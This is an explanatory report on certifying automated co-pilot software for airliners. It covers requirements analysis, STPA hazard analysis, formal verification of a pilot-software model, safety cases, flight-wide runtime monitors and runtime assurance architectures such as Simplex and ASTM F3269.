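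Disagreement can also arise when the pilot and the software have different versions of a procedure. An airline may load a revised procedure into the software before briefing the pilot, or the pilot may have the newer version. Alves and colleagues suggest that the software may need to explain a safety-related change, but they leave open whether, for other changes, it should go back to the old procedure to match the pilot.

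"Never give up" means that the software must keep flying the aircraft in conditions for which nobody could certify it. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. At cruising altitude, the margin between flying too slowly and too fast is small, and there is no truly safe way to fly without airspeed data. Pilots are advised to hold pitch and thrust constant. An automated co-pilot could do that, and perhaps slightly better, by using the last good air data and the current ground speed. On United flight 232 in 1989, the crew lost all hydraulics and steered with engine thrust. An adaptive controller might also be able to do this.

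These are the emergencies that motivated much of the research on adaptive control, and Alves and colleagues propose relaxing the certification requirements for them. Air traffic control would treat the aircraft as if its pilot had declared an emergency, and the software would try to land as soon as possible instead of completing the flight. They warn that developers might use the exception to avoid providing strong evidence in cases that are merely difficult, and that the software might enter the emergency mode when nothing was seriously wrong. The trigger in Honeywell's adaptive controller had this second weakness. Alves and colleagues rely on a separate monitor of the whole flight to prevent the software from entering the emergency mode unnecessarily.

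The unconventional implementations are search programs and learned networks, which bring the certification gaps that Rockwell Collins and SIFT had already surveyed.

### From pilots' work to written requirements

The team used cognitive work analysis to determine what the software would have to do. This method describes the constraints on a job instead of a fixed sequence of actions. If the controller changed the runway during a landing at Phoenix, a list of steps would be wrong, but the constraints would still hold because the crew must always have a clearance, the right chart and a suitable speed.

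The team interviewed a consulting pilot with experience of two-pilot corporate jets. The pilot first listed the activities in each phase of flight without assigning them to anyone. The team then examined three situations in detail: a cruise from Seattle towards Phoenix with a blocked air-data tube and icing, an approach to Phoenix with a change of runway, and an emergency landing with the co-pilot incapacitated and no alternate airport within 25 miles. For each task, they recorded what triggers it, what information it needs, what the pilot does and what should result.

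Interviews like this can uncover work that is missing from manuals, but one corporate pilot is a weak basis for airliner requirements. The team acknowledged that it could not capture every task within the project and regarded its requirements as a representative subset.

Those requirements are in three lists, covering information, functions and communication. Under the information list, the system must "obtain" information that changes before or during a flight, such as the weather, and "have knowledge of" stored material, such as terrain data. Many entries are only placeholders. Several time limits appear as "XX", and the system must know when to expect departures from standard procedure, which is close to requiring it to have good judgement.

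#### The speed brakes

Speed brakes, surfaces that add drag, illustrate how a task becomes a requirement. In the pilot's list, the task is only to apply them as required during the approach. In practice, the pilot flying sees that the aircraft is too high or too fast and asks for them, and the other pilot deploys them and confirms.

The next step is to state what manufacturers, airlines, pilots and authorities need from the system. Here the needs are general. The system must carry out and acknowledge the crew's requests, and it must question any instruction that seems unwarranted.

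The team then wrote property-based requirements, a form that Patrice Micouin first proposed. Each one constrains something observable, such as the position of the speed brakes, under stated conditions. The team wrote them in restricted English so that pilots can read them and a program can translate them into logic. "While" introduces a state, "when" a normal event, and "if" an abnormal event.

For software that may suggest using the speed brakes, the requirement is roughly that, while it is the monitoring pilot, it shall deploy them if and only if the conditions for their use are met and the pilot flying has confirmed. A less active version waits for an order. To guard against mistaken orders, a further requirement says that the software shall not deploy the speed brakes when the conditions are not met, even if the pilot asks for them.

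Writing the requirements this precisely makes conflicts easier to find. The communication requirements have the software respond to an ill-timed order by asking whether the pilot is sure. That implies a "yes" would change what the software does, but the requirement on mistaken orders has no such exception. Alves and colleagues say that the pilot's power to override depends on how much authority the designers give the software, so the most important decision is still open. In another example, a hardware fault occurs while the software is the monitoring pilot, and the software must send its warning to the monitoring pilot, which is itself. A program that checks the requirements could catch this mistake.

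The phrase "conditions to deploy speed brakes" also still needs a definition. The definitions the team did write introduced new problems. The software must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, and a stable approach requires, among other things, an airspeed no more than 20 knots above the reference landing speed. If that speed is 130 knots, a gust that briefly raised the airspeed to 151 would make the software abandon the landing, whereas a pilot might wait a moment for the speed to settle. Another requirement turns an FAA rule on minimum height over cities into an alert at 1,000 feet above the tallest nearby obstacle. It omits the rule's exception for take-off and landing, so the alert would sound on every approach over a city.

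The examples also involve less autonomy than the project set out to study. The team planned to consider levels 8 and 9 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation, where the machine acts without approval and need not report everything it does. Software that asks before deploying the speed brakes is at about level 5.

Alves and colleagues sorted the tasks into what they call 12 categories, although they describe only 11.

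| Category | Example of what the software must do |
|---|---|
| Instrument monitoring | Check that the altimeter agrees with the vertical speed indicator |
| System monitoring | Recognise engine damage from fuel flow, fan speed and exhaust readings |
| Environment monitoring | Judge visibility and distance from cloud |
| Flight controls and navigation | Set the altitude, flaps and autopilot mode |
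| Manual flying | Make a smooth turn without the autopilot |
| Crew communication | Report its actions and explain them when asked |
| Air traffic control | Recognise the aircraft's call sign and read back instructions |
| Reference material | Look up a power setting in the current manual |
| Calculations | Work out the crosswind |
| Troubleshooting and checklists | Work through the fuel-leak checklist and report any step it cannot complete |
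| Ground manoeuvring | Stop the aircraft if an obstacle is too close to a wing |

### Looking for unsafe commands

An automated co-pilot could cause an accident while carrying out its duties, even with every component working. For example, it and the pilot could have different information and give opposing commands. A list of duties does not show such hazards, and most hazard analysis in aviation concentrates on component failures.

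Alves and colleagues therefore chose Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is based on Nancy Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control. The analyst lists the accidents to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a control structure showing who commands what and the feedback they receive. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe and looks for possible causes.

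The team tried the method on the landing gear. They counted crashes, delays and lost performance as accidents, and graded each by severity. One hazard is that the gear is still up just before touchdown. The aircraft may crash or catch fire if the pilots do not know, but if they notice in time, they can abandon the landing, and the airline suffers a delay.

The control structure has two levels. At the operational level, both the pilot, using a manual control, and the software, using a message over the aircraft's network, can command the gear. At the management level, airlines train the pilot and send out new procedures, while the software receives its updates by other means. The team drew separate connections for the pilot and the software even where they carry the same command or information, because a difference between them is a new way for the system to fail. The software's side is less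 detailed because nobody had designed the software yet.

In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways. The table shows an example of each for the command that lowers the landing gear. Alves and colleagues trace the causes of the case in the first row, and the others are simple illustrations.

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The software does not lower the gear before touchdown |
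| Given when unsafe | It lowers the gear at too high a speed |
| Too early, too late or out of order | It lowers the gear too late for it to lock |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | It withdraws the command before the gear has locked |

Alves and colleagues arrange the causes in a tree. Developers may have trained the software to lower the gear only when the aircraft's mode, its sensor readings and other conditions are all correct. A failed sensor could prevent those conditions from being met, and the software would then leave the gear up, as it was trained to do. Further down the tree, the causes are that nobody tested the sensor's reliability properly and that the training did not cover such a failure.

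The published example stops at the causes, but constraints can be inferred from them. If the software cannot confirm that the gear is down by a certain height, it must warn the pilot and call for the landing to be abandoned. If sensor readings are missing or contradictory, it must ask the pilot instead of waiting. The developers must include failed sensors in training and testing.

Engineers would then have to quantify these constraints. An aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute takes about 43 seconds to reach the ground from 500 feet. If the crew needs 10 seconds to react and the gear needs 15 to extend and lock, a warning at 500 feet leaves enough time to lower it. A warning at 200 feet leaves only 17 seconds, so the crew would have to abandon the landing.

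### The limits of the method

Alves and colleagues consider STPA the most appropriate method for an automated co-pilot, provided it is extended. Their landing gear analysis was only a demonstration and was not meant to be complete, so it cannot show how many hazards STPA would miss.

The method depends heavily on the analyst's skill and knowledge, and the team was unsure whether the method could find every hazard of a system with no operating history. It can also take too much work. If a cockpit had 50 commands and the safety of each depended on ten yes-or-no conditions, an analyst checking for all four types of unsafe command would have 204,800 cases to consider. Alves and colleagues therefore want to automate most of the analysis. They also want it to include the system's architecture, its functional requirements and the assumptions built into each part about the others, because most published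 examples show a single automated controller at one level.

A more fundamental difficulty is that the cockpit would have two intelligent controllers, the pilot and the software. A pilot who unexpectedly moves the gear lever may suspect a failed sensor, in which case the software should ask about the action and not oppose it. But Alves and colleagues also want the software to take over if the pilot is incapacitated or intends harm. The software may have to distinguish these cases quickly, from much the same evidence.

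Even a good detector could make many wrong decisions because incapacitation is rare. Suppose it happens on one flight in 100,000 and the software always detects it, but also raises a false alarm on one flight in 10,000. Ten of every eleven takeovers would then be from a healthy pilot. Analysts can use STPA to identify a wrongful takeover as an unsafe command, but the method does not show how to balance the risk of one against the risk of failing to take over.

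### A machine-checked model of the crew

Collins Aerospace and the Florida Institute of Technology later analysed a working prototype in a NASA-sponsored project called Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems (AHMIIAS). The prototype, a co-pilot for short passenger flights over cities, ran in a flight simulator with a model of the AW609 tilt-rotor. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, describe two scenarios in which the pilot makes the final decision. In one, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The software detects that the GPS position differs from those given by a laser sensor and an inertial sensor, and the pilot accepts or rejects its warning. In the other, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and aborts the landing, and the software proposes other sites.

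The team described the crew in the Architecture Analysis and Design Language, with components for the pilot, the software, the three position sensors and a weight-on-wheels sensor. They wrote guarantees for the pilot's and the software's behaviour, then used a tool called AGREE to check whether these guarantees together imply properties of the whole crew. Honeywell had recommended this kind of compositional verification for adaptive controllers, and the team applied it to a system that includes a human pilot.

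Engineers cannot make a pilot keep a guarantee, so the pilot's guarantees are assumptions. One assumption is that the pilot responds to every warning about an unreliable sensor at the next time step. The cockpit display can enforce some other assumptions, for instance by disabling the abort button when the aircraft is not landing.

The team proved nine properties. One is that if the pilot rejects a warning about the sensor in use, the software keeps using that sensor. Another is that if the sensor in use is unreliable, either the pilot rejected the warning, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier. This rules out the software continuing to use a bad sensor without warning the pilot when a good one is available.

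Other properties add little. The property that the pilot responds to warnings repeats an assumption about the pilot. Three more together establish that there is never exactly one reliable sensor, which already follows from the definition. A sensor counts as reliable if its position is close enough to that of at least one other sensor, so the other sensor must be reliable too.

The definition could also mislead the crew even when all nine properties hold. Suppose positions must agree to within 20 metres. GPS is correct, but the laser and inertial sensors are wrong by 60 and 70 metres in the same direction. Because those two agree, the software reports that GPS is unreliable, and a pilot who trusts that report switches to a wrong position.

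The team also had to show that the prototype met its requirements. They had written the prototype as a set of rules in Soar, a system for modelling human reasoning, so they built a translator from Soar to the language of the model checker nuXmv. They ran 24 queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing. The model checker produced unrealistic counterexamples, such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle, until the team added information about how the aircraft responds.

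The project found nine errors: five in the software's design, two in the translation, one in the software's requirements and one in the assumptions about the pilot. In one design error, the rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not 0.9 itself, and the throttle could exceed its maximum. One translation error was more worrying because it made the model checker prove properties that should have failed. The team became suspicious when the proofs finished immediately.

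Another error survived the proofs of both the architecture and the prototype. In the architecture model, the software recommends switching only to a reliable sensor, but the prototype did not check whether the new sensor was reliable. The team had proved only that the prototype does not change sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees, which holds even if the new sensor is also faulty. They noticed the difference when they matched the two models. They had developed the model and the prototype in parallel, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend building the software from the architecture model in future.

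The 2021 work left out late or missing responses from the pilot, hardware faults and learning. Davis reports in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* that the finished project also analysed faults such as a delayed response. The team added a function that learns how early a pilot wants a warning about a doubtful sensor, then proved each requirement again. A single warning threshold is much easier to handle than the gains of a flight controller. The two scenarios also assume a capable pilot who makes the final decision, so they do not test the "never give up" case.

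### Reduced crews in 2026

Airliners still fly with two pilots. EASA has studied a proposal from manufacturers to let one pilot fly during the cruise while the other sleeps, known as extended minimum-crew operations. The manufacturers argued that existing automation, with new procedures and training, could make this workable. EASA also studied full single-pilot operations, with one pilot in the cockpit from take-off to landing.

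The researchers concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). Equivalent safety was the condition for allowing flights with one pilot, though the finding does not prove that such flights are more dangerous. EASA now wants manufacturers to develop and evaluate more advanced "smart" cockpits first. Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reported that the agency had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

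EASA's planned rules for AI do not yet settle the matter either. Its first proposal covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. EASA had not yet responded to public comments on that proposal in September 2026, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). In June, EASA extended its concept paper on AI to more advanced automation, including operations with no human present. The first proposal might cover software that only monitors and advises, but probably not software that takes over from an incapacitated pilot.

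In September 2026, the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let a single pilot fly older Cessna Citation business jets, citing safety concerns and widespread noncompliance with the exemptions' conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later, it was considering a way to restore the permission through a supplemental type certificate, which approves a change to an existing aircraft design (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*). The dispute does not concern automated co-pilots.

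In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined a campaign by pilots' unions to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck of every passenger aircraft, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The ITF warned that manufacturers, with support from some airlines, were still proposing to leave one pilot alone at the controls for parts of a flight. The unions have an interest in protecting jobs, as manufacturers do in selling aircraft, but Alves and colleagues lend support to the unions' argument that two pilots check each other's work. They suggest that the need for a second opinion may be the main reason for having two pilots.

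## The safety argument and monitoring design proposed for the automated co-pilot

Alves and colleagues propose two ways to compensate for the missing second pilot. Developers would write an explicit argument that the aircraft is safe, which the authority would examine before the software enters service, and an independent monitor would check each flight as it happens.

### Where existing evidence runs short

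DO-178C doesn't explain why the evidence it requires shows that software is safe. Alves and colleagues think this has worked because engineers have decades of experience with the kinds of control software and displays it covers. For example, authorities let aircraft fly for a limited time with some faults in their engine controllers, largely because experience across whole fleets supports it, and because each controller affects only one engine. An automated co-pilot would have no such record and could affect almost everything in the cockpit. Engineers also have no earlier analysis to adapt, because the industry has never analysed a human pilot's possible failures the way it analyses a component's.

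Safety also depends on routine work outside the software, such as putting new flight rules into practice, which today's safety assessments take for granted. The pilot and the software would receive such changes by different routes, so engineers would have to model both routes and work out what happens if a change reaches one of them late.

Alves and colleagues propose property-based assurance, which means showing that particular properties hold without expecting engineers to predict everything such software will do. A weak property, such as the fuel limit on the cargo aircraft's planner, may be predictable when the full behaviour is not. Engineers can prove some properties before flight and monitor others during it.

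### Rushby's argument for safety cases

Much of this reasoning dates from April 2009, when Rushby's NASA-funded paper *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* applied it to software that learns. A safety case is an assurance case about safety.

Standards such as DO-178B list the evidence that developers must produce, but not the claims it supports or the argument that connects them, so it is hard to tell whether the evidence is good enough. In *Safety Cases for Certification*, for example, Rushby asked whether modified condition/decision coverage is evidence of good testing or of good requirements. If tests miss part of the code, the tests may be poor or the requirements may have left something out. Standards work best in fields that change slowly, where committees have time to incorporate lessons from earlier systems.

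In *Certifying for the Unexpected*, Rushby had also complained that DO-178B concerns correctness and not safety. The requirements for a learning controller are deliberately incomplete, so he proposed extending the safety analysis down into the software. Engineers would identify what hazards the learning could create and what prevents each one, rather than having to show that a neural network is correct.

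Rushby expected passenger aircraft to use adaptive control only when the conventional controller could no longer cope, so the trigger for switching matters a great deal, as it does in Honeywell's design. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were recovering from a major upset when the aircraft's electronics rejected a roll rate above 40 degrees a second as implausible. The roll rate was real, but the electronics reset and the pilots lost all their instruments. Rushby proposed deriving the trigger from the safety case. A good safety case lists every assumption the conventional controller depends on, so a monitor could check those assumptions in flight and switch to adaptive control only when one fails.

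### Claims, argument and evidence

*The future of goal-based assurance cases*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, describes an assurance case as a documented case that a system will meet its critical requirements. The case consists of a claim, supporting evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence is sufficient.

In the simplest example from Alves and colleagues, two subclaims together support a claim that some software is correct. One is that the testing was adequate, which is supported by test results and an account of how the testers chose the tests. The other is that the program on the aircraft is the one that was tested, which is supported by version records. A step from evidence to a subclaim is an evidential step, and a step from subclaims to a higher claim is a reasoning step. The team separates them because reviewers have to weigh evidence but can check reasoning by logic.

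The same structure can be applied to the co-pilot's speed brakes. The main claim in this illustrative case is that the software never deploys them when that would be unsafe.

| Subclaim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Whenever deployment is unsafe, the written conditions for it are false | Hazard analysis, review by pilots, simulator flights |
| The software judges correctly whether the conditions are true | Tests with failed and conflicting sensors |
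| The software sends no "deploy" command when it judges the conditions false | A model-checking proof of the last step before the command goes out |
| The software can move the speed brakes only by sending that command | Inspection of every connection between the software and the aircraft |

If the four subclaims hold, the software cannot deploy the speed brakes when doing so is unsafe, however it reaches its decision. By the last subclaim, it can deploy them only by sending the command, which it does only if it judges the conditions true. Under the subclaims, that judgement is correct, and the conditions are false whenever deployment is unsafe.

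### The standard of inference

Alves and colleagues hold reasoning steps to a strict standard called natural language deductivism. Reviewers treat an argument in ordinary language as an attempted proof, so the claim must be true if the subclaims are. Unlike a mathematical proof, the argument starts from premises that are only reasonable or plausible, and its conclusion is no more certain than they are. Most approaches to assurance cases require only that the subclaims strongly suggest the claim.

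Suppose the developers argued that the software would never misuse the speed brakes because it had not done so in 500 simulated approaches. The claim could be false even if the evidence were true, so the argument is invalid. To fix it, they would have to add the premise that the 500 approaches covered every relevant situation. Few reviewers would accept that premise without much more evidence.

The evidence for each subclaim must also pass some threshold of credibility, and small doubts add up. If developers are 95% confident in each of the four speed-brake subclaims and their doubts are independent, they can be only about 81% confident that all four are true. With 100 subclaims at 99% each, their confidence falls to 37%. Alves and colleagues describe real assurance cases as huge, so the thresholds would have to be very high. They recommend probability calculations for exploring such questions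 but do not require them for each case.

The team also wants the argument to be indefeasible, meaning that nobody can think of new information that would overturn it. This standard is hard to meet for a co-pilot that works with people and encounters unpredictable weather. If unknown dangers remain, the safety case may include a subclaim that covers them all. No evidence can support this subclaim, but it makes the gap explicit, which the team prefers to abandoning the standard.

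An imperfect safety argument can still make later flying experience more informative. Suppose the argument leaves engineers 90% confident that the software has no faults. If a faulty version would fail about once in 10,000 hours, their confidence should exceed 99% after 30,000 hours without a failure. If a faulty version would fail only once in ten million hours, the same experience would leave their confidence almost unchanged. The analysis that Alves and colleagues recommend therefore makes worst-case assumptions about such faults.

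### Arguments written to reach a chosen conclusion

The main criticism of assurance cases is that a developer who wants approval can start from the conclusion and collect evidence that fits. The British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, which killed 14 people, found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Rushby accepted that a large argument can look plausible and still have hidden flaws, and that a standard such as DO-178B at least sets a minimum level of quality.

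Alves and colleagues reply that someone should look for ways to defeat each assurance case. The strict standard of inference helps the challenger, who needs to find only one situation in which the subclaims are true and the claim is false. They also suggest turning future editions of DO-178C and ARP4754A into templates for assurance cases, which could preserve the minimum level of quality.

Rushby's own reply was to have a computer check parts of the argument. He took a common safety design in which two computers perform the same calculation and a checker raises a fault signal if their outputs differ. An informal argument says that independent faults are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer, so a result without a fault signal must be right. He described the design to a model checker called SAL without specifying what the computers calculate. SAL looked for cases where the claim fails,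 and he added an assumption to exclude each one. He ended with three:

- If both computers are faulty, their outputs differ.
- If they receive different sensor data, their outputs differ.
- If they receive the same sensor data, the data are correct.

SAL then proved the claim, and it found a counterexample whenever one of the assumptions was missing. A reviewer who read only the informal argument might have accepted it without asking how the sensor data reach the two computers.

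The proof applies only to the design as modelled. The checker in the model never fails, for instance, and Rushby notes that a shared power supply has to be considered separately. Automated checking is therefore good at catching faulty logic, but less good at catching evidence that was judged too generously or hazards that were left out. Catching those depends largely on whether the challenger is independent of the developer and knows the system well. SRI and Honeywell later returned to the problem with the University of Washington. *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes their work for a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, that aims to automate the evaluation of assurance evidence.

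### Monitoring one function or the whole flight

An assurance case for the co-pilot would rely heavily on monitoring, and Alves and colleagues compare two monitor designs. A conventional monitor checks a single function. For a fuel management system, it reads the inputs, the outputs and perhaps some internal values, and checks them against properties taken from the system's requirements. The same kind of monitor could check the automated co-pilot.

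The team prefers a "pervasive monitor", which checks the state of the whole aircraft and its surroundings, including the effects of the human pilot's actions. "Pervasive" refers to this coverage, and the monitor itself can run in one place, perhaps with duplicates, if the aircraft's data network is reliable. Airliners should have such a network, but smaller aircraft may need one added.

A pervasive monitor compares the flight with a model of safe flight drawn from sources such as the FAA's handbooks. This model can be much simpler than the co-pilot. Software that decides when to retract the landing gear may need complicated logic, but the monitor might only check that, except in an emergency, the gear is retracted whenever the aircraft is more than 5,000 feet above the ground or flying faster than 250 knots. International bodies could maintain the general rules, and manufacturers could add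 limits for each aircraft type.

The developers would have to show that few or no good flights break the rules and that every unsafe departure breaks at least one. Both are hard to show. The team's minimum-height rule would not meet the first requirement because it raises an alert on every approach over a city.

The two designs suit different failures:

| What goes wrong | Conventional monitor | Pervasive monitor |
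|---|---|---|
| The software breaks one of its requirements | Can catch it at once | Catches it only if the flight breaks a safety rule |
| The software meets a requirement that is itself wrong | Misses it | Can catch the effect on the flight |
| The human pilot makes a dangerous mistake | Misses it | Can catch it |
| Two functions work as specified but conflict | Misses it | Can catch the conflict or its effect |

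The last row may describe what happened to Emirates flight 521 in 2016. Alves and colleagues cite speculation that, during an aborted landing, the landing gear retracted because its logic classified the aircraft as airborne, while other logic blocked go-around thrust because it classified the aircraft as on the ground. Monitors that checked each function separately might have found no fault in either. The team therefore wants all functions that must act together to use one trustworthy assessment of the situation. It also wants each part of the automation to have documented guarantees and assumptions about the other parts, so that engineers can check whether the parts fit together.

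### The robot arm and the yoke

For another DARPA programme, the Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System (ALIAS), Aurora Flight Sciences built a robot arm that works the ordinary cockpit controls. In a video of the prototype, part of the arm pushes the yoke forward and turns it clockwise for four seconds while the arm is carrying out a correct action. Such a push can disconnect the autopilot, and Alves and colleagues write that accidental bumps like this have led to the loss of at least two airliners.

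The video is meant as a warning about robots in the cockpit, but it also illustrates the difference between a conventional monitor and a pervasive one. If the requirement is only that the hand operate the right switch, the arm has met it, and a conventional monitor detects nothing wrong. To catch this, the designers would have had to foresee the elbow hitting the yoke and write a requirement against it. A pervasive monitor could detect the unexpected yoke movement or the loss of the autopilot without having to identify the arm as the cause.

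The monitor would detect the problem only after the push had begun, which might be too late close to the ground. It could also miss dangers that do not yet affect the flight. The prototype arm was too slow to be useful, and Alves and colleagues warn that a faster one could break a window or pin the pilot away from the controls. If the pilot were trapped during steady cruise, the aircraft might still satisfy every rule about speed, height and configuration. The designers would therefore have to make the arm itself safer, for example by limiting its reach or force. They could also replace the arm by connecting the software to the aircraft's data network, but this can delay existing signals.

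The speed-brake argument would also fail if the arm could knock the lever, because the software could then move the speed brakes without sending a speed-brake command. A challenger who asked about the arm's whole path might find this problem without a physical test.

Alves and colleagues first suggest that, after an alarm, the software or the pilot should correct the problem and only the pilot may override the alarm. They later describe a monitor that intervenes with its own, more restrictive commands. They point out that no design can both stop a malicious pilot and let the pilot overrule faulty software in the same situation, because either the pilot or the software must have final authority.

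### How good the monitor must be

Alves and colleagues estimate the risk per hour as at most

*c*₁ × *F* × *P*₁ + *c*₂ × *P*₂.

Here *F* is the chance that the aircraft, including its pilot and software, gets into a potentially unsafe condition, and *P*₁ is the chance that the monitor misses it. *P*₂ is the chance of a false alarm, and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of a missed danger and a false alarm.

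Because a missed danger could be catastrophic, the team wants *F* × *P*₁ to be about one in a billion per hour. It suggests a *P*₁ of at most 0.1, a figure it admits is arbitrary. The pilot, the co-pilot software and the rest of the aircraft would then have to keep *F* to about one in 100 million per hour without the monitor, which would reduce the risk only by a further factor of ten.

The team would reach this *P*₁ by being 90% confident that the monitor is perfect, meaning that it will never fail. Because a perfect monitor works in every situation, engineers can multiply the main system's failure rate by the chance that the monitor is imperfect. In an example from Rushby, a system that fails once in 1,000 uses, paired with one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, gives a combined failure rate of one in a million. Two systems that each fail once in 1,000 uses may fail together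 far more often than that, because the same difficult situation can make both fail.

Nobody can measure the chance that a single monitor is perfect, so the figure is a judgement based on the assurance case. If the same engineers misread a flight rule in both the software and the monitor, their estimates for the two would not be independent. Alves and colleagues say the monitor's failures must be independent of the rest of the aircraft, but they allow the monitor to use the same sensors as the software if it interprets the readings differently. A different interpretation might not be enough on a flight like Air France 447, where ice blocked the airspeed tubes.

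False alarms are a harder problem. The team allows one per aircraft per year, which it converts to about one in 10,000 hours. At that rate, an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would have one roughly every three years. But if genuine dangers occur once in 100 million hours, there would be 10,000 false alarms for each genuine alarm. The ratio would improve if the monitor also gave useful warnings about milder problems. Otherwise pilots might learn to ignore it, as the team fears.

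Alves and colleagues say that checking a flight against a finished model is straightforward, but that it is "a daunting challenge" to design a monitor that covers every critical situation and is still simple enough to verify. They recommend starting with a small set of rules.

### A logic of what pilots know and believe

In an appendix, Alves and colleagues tested one logic for representing a pilot's beliefs. In *Formal analysis of pilot error with agent safety logic*, Ahrenbach and Goodloe had used this logic to explain four accidents. Alves's team encoded it in PVS, a theorem prover, to check the reasoning. Ahrenbach had earlier encoded it in another prover, Coq.

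The logic distinguishes knowledge, which must be true, from belief, which may be false. A pilot cannot believe both a statement and its opposite. A pilot who believes something also believes that he knows it, and a pilot who takes an action believes he knows that the conditions for its safety hold.

On Air India flight 855, the captain's attitude indicator wrongly showed a bank to the right, and he commanded a steep bank to the left. Let *P* be the statement that all the attitude indicators show a steep right bank. *P* was false, so the captain did not know *P*. Under the rules of the logic, his action implies that he believed he knew *P*. He therefore could not have known that he did not know *P*, because his beliefs would then have been contradictory. Ahrenbach and Goodloe attribute the crash to this failure of "negative introspection", the ability to know what one does not know, and they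 explain the other three accidents in the same way.

PVS confirmed that each step follows from the axioms, but Alves and colleagues found that nothing in the encoded theorem connects the action with *P*. If *P* meant "today is Christmas Day", PVS would prove, on any other date, that the captain's ignorance about Christmas caused the crash.

The flaw also makes the encoded axioms inconsistent. Since the theorem holds for any statement, a pilot who takes any action must believe he knows that today is Christmas and also believe he knows that it is not, but another axiom forbids contradictory beliefs. PVS could therefore prove any statement from these axioms. A repaired version would have to tie each action to its own safety conditions.

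Alves and colleagues also object to the treatment of negative introspection, the principle that someone who does not know something knows that he does not know it. Many logics of knowledge assume it, but Ahrenbach and Goodloe left it out and then blamed the accidents on its absence. Simply adding it does not work either. A pilot who believes *P* believes he knows it, so he cannot know that he does not know it. With negative introspection, it follows that he knows *P*, so *P* must be true and no pilot could ever hold a false belief.

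The explanation also fits some of the accidents poorly. The crews of Birgenair flight 301 and Aeroperú flight 603 knew their instruments were faulty, but they could not fly safely without reliable air data. The Air India captain more plainly held a false belief, which other instruments could have corrected. Alves and colleagues therefore think automation would be more useful if it compared the sensors, found the faulty one and challenged the false belief or the dangerous action.

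A small model loosely based on the Air France 447 accident tracks the state of the aircraft separately from what the pilot believes about it. The SAL model checker found a path to a stall in four steps. The airspeed tubes become blocked, which disconnects the autopilot and disables the stall protection. The instruments then disagree, and the pilot notices that the autopilot is off but still believes that the stall protection is working. The pilot pulls back on the stick, and the aircraft stalls. The pilot's belief becomes correct only in the last step.

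This model is easier to understand than the logic, but the team considers both approaches too preliminary to recommend or reject. The team expects future work on automated co-pilots to need explicit models of pilots' beliefs. The SAL model includes a rule that makes the pilot pull back in exactly these circumstances, so the search traced the consequences of a known mistake rather than discovering a new one.

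## Runtime assurance as an alternative to verifying the complex function

The pervasive monitor proposed for the automated co-pilot would add protection to software that engineers had already tried to make safe. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a later NASA contractor report, examined whether a monitor could replace some of that effort. The team designed the same flight-control software twice on paper, once by the usual methods and once with a monitor, and counted the work each design would need. Team members came from Electron International, Barron Associates and Architecture Technology Corporation, and NASA and the FAA jointly funded the study.

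Runtime assurance lets an aircraft use a function that nobody has fully verified, provided that verified software monitors it and can take over from it. The unverified function, called the complex function, could be a neural network, an adaptive controller or a commercial product whose source code the aircraft manufacturer cannot obtain.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

The complex function calculates a command for the aircraft several times a second. A monitor checks the command, the state of the aircraft or both against limits that engineers set in advance. A switch passes the command on if everything is within limits, and otherwise passes on a command from a backup function. The backup can be much simpler than the complex function because it only has to keep the aircraft safe, for example by holding a hover.

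The design descends from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that factories could replace control software without stopping the plant. In one version, an experimental controller runs the new software until the plant reaches the edge of the region from which a safety controller can recover it. The safety controller then steers the plant back to conditions that a well-tested baseline controller can handle, and the baseline controller takes over. For linear systems, engineers can calculate these regions with Lyapunov's method.

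Early versions ran all the controllers on one processor, so they protected against bad control software but not against a failure of the operating system or the computer. A later version put the monitor and the safety controller on separate hardware. Barron Associates began developing similar ideas for aircraft at about the same time.

ASTM, an international standards organisation, turned the approach into standard F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, appeared in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also suit parts of crewed ones. It adds an input manager to the required components described above. The input manager checks sensor data before the monitor and the backup use it, for instance by rejecting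 impossible values and comparing independent measurements.

The standard distinguishes a trigger threshold from the outer bounds of safe operation. Crossing the threshold starts a recovery, while crossing the outer bounds means the runtime assurance has failed. Designers must also work out the coverage of the runtime assurance, meaning the conditions where at least one monitor can detect the danger and at least one backup can deal with it. If the monitors work in any wind but the only backup works in winds up to 30 knots, the coverage stops at 30 knots, and the designers must keep the system from being used in stronger winds.

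US Air Force F-16s already carry a runtime assurance system that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and returns control once the path is clear. ASTM uses this type of system as an example and classes the pilot as the unassured function. Even a licensed pilot may become disoriented or lose consciousness.

### When the switch has to act

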